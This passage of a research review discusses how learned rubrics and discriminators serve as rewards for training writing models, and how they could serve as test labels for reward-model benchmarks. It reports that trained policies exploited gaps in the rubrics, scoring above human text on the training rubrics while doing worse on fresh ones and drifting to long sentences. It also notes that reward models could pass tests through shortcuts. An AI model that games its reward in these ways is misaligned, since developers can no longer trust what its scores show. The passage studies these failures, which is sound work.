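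The result also depends on the discriminator's input. When Damani and colleagues gave it full stories, it relied heavily on length and training became unstable, so they gave it summaries of plot, style and tone instead.

Li and colleagues used expert writing to correct the rubrics that had favoured machine text. A language model repeatedly revised the instructions for writing rubrics so that published sections would outscore machine-written ones by as much as possible. The revisions used sections from only eight papers. On five other papers, the human version had trailed by an average of 4.2 points before the revisions and led by 2.8 afterwards. The revised rubrics rewarded concise writing and leaving out material that belongs elsewhere. The researchers then trained Qwen3.5-27B with the rubrics as the reward, looked for new differences between its writing and the experts', and repeated the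 process.

In blind comparisons, the researchers preferred the trained model's paper sections to the untrained model's by 16 to 2, and its story continuations by 19 to 1. They did the judging themselves and compared the model only with its earlier version, so these results don't show that it writes as well as an expert. On Wikipedia sections, scored on a scale where the human originals count as 10, training raised the model's score only from 2.7 to 4.0, while GPT-5.6 scored 8.9.

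Training also exposed gaps in the learned rubrics. After one round, the policy's paper sections scored 11.0 on the rubrics used in training, higher than the human originals, but 7.0 on the next set of rubrics, where the untrained model had scored 10.4. A second round of training brought the score on those rubrics back to 10.4. In the story task, the average sentence grew from 13 words to 27, although the human authors averaged 17. Adding a simple program that compared features such as sentence length with the human text reduced the average to about 20 words. The rubric score was 8.2 with or without that program, so the rubrics evidently did not detect the change in sentence length.

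### Labels for a test or signals for training?

A training signal can be useful even if it is often wrong, as long as it improves the policy, but a test label has to be right about the particular pair and come from a source other than the kind of model being tested.

Programs that check stated constraints can supply such labels if the tester keeps the responses otherwise equal in quality, so that the label covers only the constraint. Malik and colleagues tried to do this by taking all the responses to a prompt from one model. RewardAgent's total includes a reward model's score and a language model's judgment of the facts, so a test that used it as a label would measure agreement with RewardAgent.

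Ties also provides real labels, since people can confirm by hand that violet is as good an answer as red. These labels apply only where a reward model should score the answers equally.

A rubric could label open-ended pairs if the asker wrote or at least approved its items and weights. Yue and colleagues criticize rubrics that a model generates for each request, not those that people write for a benchmark. An asker might still read the toasts and find that the rubric left out what mattered, so it would be wise to also record which toast they choose. A rubric that a model wrote alone is better suited to training, and even then a developer should first check that it doesn't make the judge worse.

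Damani and colleagues' discriminator can only be a training signal, because its scores change with the policy. The expert texts behind Li and colleagues' rubrics are more promising. Because it is known who wrote each section, a tester could pair expert sections with machine-written ones and label the expert sections as better. But a reward model might pass by recognising machine prose, much as it could pass the maths part of the first RewardBench by recognising the human solution.

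Pairing strong human writing with weak human writing would remove that shortcut. Li and colleagues' learned rubrics scored sections from the best-written papers 1.39 points above GPT-5.6's versions, but sections from poorly written papers only 0.37 above, so the rubrics seem to detect some differences in quality between human writers. Someone would still have to decide which papers are well written to label the test pairs, so the test would again rest on human judgement, as WritingPreferenceBench does.
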